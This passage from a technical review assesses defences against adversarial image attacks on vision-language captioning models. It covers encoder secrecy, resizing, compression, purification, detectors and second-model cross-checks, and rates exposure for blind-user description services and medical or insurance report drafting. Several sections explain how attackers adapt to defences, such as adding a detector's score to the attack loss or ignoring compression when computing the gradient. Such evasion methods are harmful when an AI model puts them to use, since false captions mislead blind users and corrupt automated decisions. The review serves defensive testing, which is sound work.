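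Withholding the encoder's name or weights has a similar effect, with similar limits. Adversarial images made on standard CLIP barely affected Qwen-VL's captions even at 16/255, but those made on TeCoA lowered the caption score by about a quarter. Targeted transfer attacks at the same budget have also succeeded against current commercial models with secret encoders. Secrecy makes attacks harder without reducing caption quality, so it is worth having, but a tester should not count it as the main defence.

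### Resizing, compression and purification

Cleaning the image before it reaches the encoder is attractive because it requires no changes to the model, but there is little evidence that it protects captioning systems. Mei and colleagues state that they did not investigate defences against their attack, and Wang, Ma and colleagues propose some without testing them.

Resizing an image can weaken an attacker's changes to its pixels. Halving the width and height by averaging replaces each block of four pixels with one. If the attacker changed each pixel by 8/255 up or down, with unrelated signs, the typical change after averaging is 4/255. An attacker who knows about the resizing can change all four pixels in a block in the same direction, which preserves the full 8/255. The attacker then has only a quarter as many values to choose freely, and that restriction may or may not be enough to stop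 the attack.

Compression similarly removes fine detail. It also rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a plain PGD attack through the compression step would fail. That failure is weak evidence of security, because the attacker can compress the image when computing the features and ignore the compression when computing the gradient.

If the service picks the crop or size at random, the attacker can average over many random choices r and minimise

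E[ cos( V(r(x′)), V(r(x)) ) ]

where V gives the patch tokens. A test of any such filter should therefore report success rates for an attacker who ignores it and one who plans for it, and the effect of the filter on clean captions.

Purification uses a generative model to redraw the image without the perturbation. This can remove patterns that survive resizing, but the redrawn image may lose or invent details, such as the letters on a sign. Purification may also preserve the recognisable shapes that some transfer attacks leave, because they look like real content.

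*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes a different way to clean an attacked image, adding a second perturbation that pushes the image's features away from where the attacker put them. The method needs no retraining, but the paper studies image classification, not captioning. A push in an uncertain direction may damage a full description more than a class label, so the method needs a separate test on captions.

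### Detection and a second captioning model

A detector is meant to identify altered images so that the service can refuse them. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest looking for inconsistencies in the encoder's features. Even an accurate detector can be impractical when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million uploads are attacks, and the detector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of clean images. It would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 clean images, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

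An attacker who has the detector can also include it in the loss:

cos( V(x′), V(x) ) + λ · D(x′)

where D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets its importance. PGD then looks for an image that spoils the description without raising suspicion. A detection rate measured only on ordinary attacks says nothing about such images.

Another option is to run a second captioning model with a different encoder and compare the two descriptions. Mei and colleagues' transfer results show why this could work. Adversarial images made using mPLUG-Owl2's encoder at 16/255 lowered that model's score to 9.1, but Qwen-VL still scored 131.8 on them. Qwen-VL's descriptions would have been nearly normal, so comparing them with mPLUG-Owl2's would have revealed the attack.

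The two encoders must differ enough to disagree on adversarial images. Standard CLIP and FARE would disagree on images made using CLIP, but images made using TeCoA at 8/255 lowered LLaVA's scores to between 22.1 and 25.3 whether it used CLIP, TeCoA or FARE.

The comparison still works if an attacker corrupts both descriptions, because two models are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. To avoid detection, the attacker must make both models give the same wrong description, which requires a targeted attack on two encoders at once. That should be much harder than attacking one, because targeted attacks often fail even on a single known encoder.

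The check also requires a second model. Two correct captions of the same photograph can mention different things, so the tester has to measure how often clean images trigger a warning. Refusing every time the captions disagree also helps an attacker who only wants the service to fail.

### Judging the exposure of a deployed system

An attack's success rate becomes a risk only if someone can deliver the image and something follows from the description. Four questions cover most of what a tester needs to find out:

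| Question | Lower exposure | Higher exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Who can supply images? | Staff, or equipment that outsiders cannot reach | Anyone who can upload, post or send a file |
| Is the encoder public and unchanged? | No, and its close relatives are private too | Yes |
| What acts on the caption? | A person who can check it | Software that acts at once |
| Does a person see the image? | Yes, beside the caption and before anything happens | No, or only afterwards |

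Published results on encoder-only attacks are the right comparison for a captioning system whose encoder is public and unchanged. If the encoder is private, the right comparison is with transfer attacks, including those made on robust encoders.

The right measure of an attack's success depends on what uses the caption. Untargeted success rates matter for a filter that searches captions for banned words, while exact-match rates matter for a program that follows web addresses in its input.

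A perturbation limit such as 8/255 is set because somebody might notice a larger change. If nobody ever looks at the image, the limit has no purpose, and the attacker could simply submit a different picture. An adversarial image therefore helps an attacker mainly when the picture must look right to people but produce the wrong caption.

Published success rates are averages over random images, but an attacker can choose a favourable image and try again. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, 50 attempts would give a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Limits on uploads therefore reduce exposure even when the attack needs no trial queries.

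### Descriptions for blind users

Attackers have little opportunity to tamper with photographs that a blind person takes and sends straight to a description service. The attacks in this literature alter the image file, so someone would have to interfere with the phone or the connection. Pictures on websites and in messages are more exposed because anyone can post them. They also suit an adversarial attack because sighted readers and moderators find nothing wrong with the picture, while a blind reader receives the false description and cannot compare it with the image.

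Research has demonstrated part of this threat. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. A full-access attack at 2/255 reduced accuracy from 38.8 percent to zero with standard CLIP, while accuracy under the same attack was 24.5 percent with FARE. The attacks that made LLaVA output exact text, including a web address, also needed full access. Attackers with access to only the encoder have spoiled ordinary captions almost completely and sometimes forced a chosen meaning.

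Harm to a blind person, such as taking the wrong medicine after a false description of its label, is still hypothetical. These experiments tested research models on stored photographs and did not involve an assistive service or its users.

The accuracy lost by switching to a robust encoder, by contrast, has been measured, and it would affect users every day. The loss is greatest in reading text, which blind people often need a description service to do. Their photographs can also be blurred or badly lit. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares LLaVA's outputs when it uses several robust encoders on images with common corruptions of increasing severity. A developer should run a similar check on users' own photographs before switching.

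A service can compromise by keeping the standard encoder for pictures from the user's camera and using a robust encoder, or a second captioning model, for pictures from other people. When the two models produce conflicting captions, the service can tell the user that the description is uncertain instead of withholding it.

### Automated report writing

The exposure of a system that drafts reports from images can depend heavily on where the images come from. If a hospital's scanner sends its files directly to the model, an attacker needs access to the hospital's network or help from an employee. If an insurer lets claimants upload photographs or scans, the person who supplies the file may gain from a false report.

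Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that altered scans could support insurance fraud or hide a disease from automated screening, and Ye and colleagues warn of incorrect diagnoses. Neither paper demonstrates these harms. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested their attack on ordinary photographs and did not interact with any deployed service. A convincing medical report would probably be a harder target than the general descriptions they used, because the body part, the finding and the usual wording all have to be right.

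Hiding a finding is easier than forcing the system to produce a chosen text, since any normal-looking report is enough. A tester should therefore measure how often altering the image removes the finding from the report and how often the report matches the chosen text.

Results for photographs, including those for defences, may not hold for specialised images. In Schlarmann and colleagues' classification tests, FARE trained at 4/255 lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean satellite images from 62.6 to 18.3 percent, a far larger loss than on most photographs. On a two-class set of tissue images, standard CLIP scored 52.0 percent and FARE 50.0, both close to chance. A developer of a medical system would need to train and test a robust encoder on the relevant kind of scan.

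How the draft report is used may matter more than the choice of encoder. If software pays a claim or closes a case based on the report, one successful adversarial image is enough to cause a wrong decision. A radiologist who examines the scan before signing can correct the draft, because the alteration is usually too slight to affect what they see. That protection weakens if they read the draft first and look at the scan only to confirm it, so the system should prompt them for their own finding before showing the generated report.
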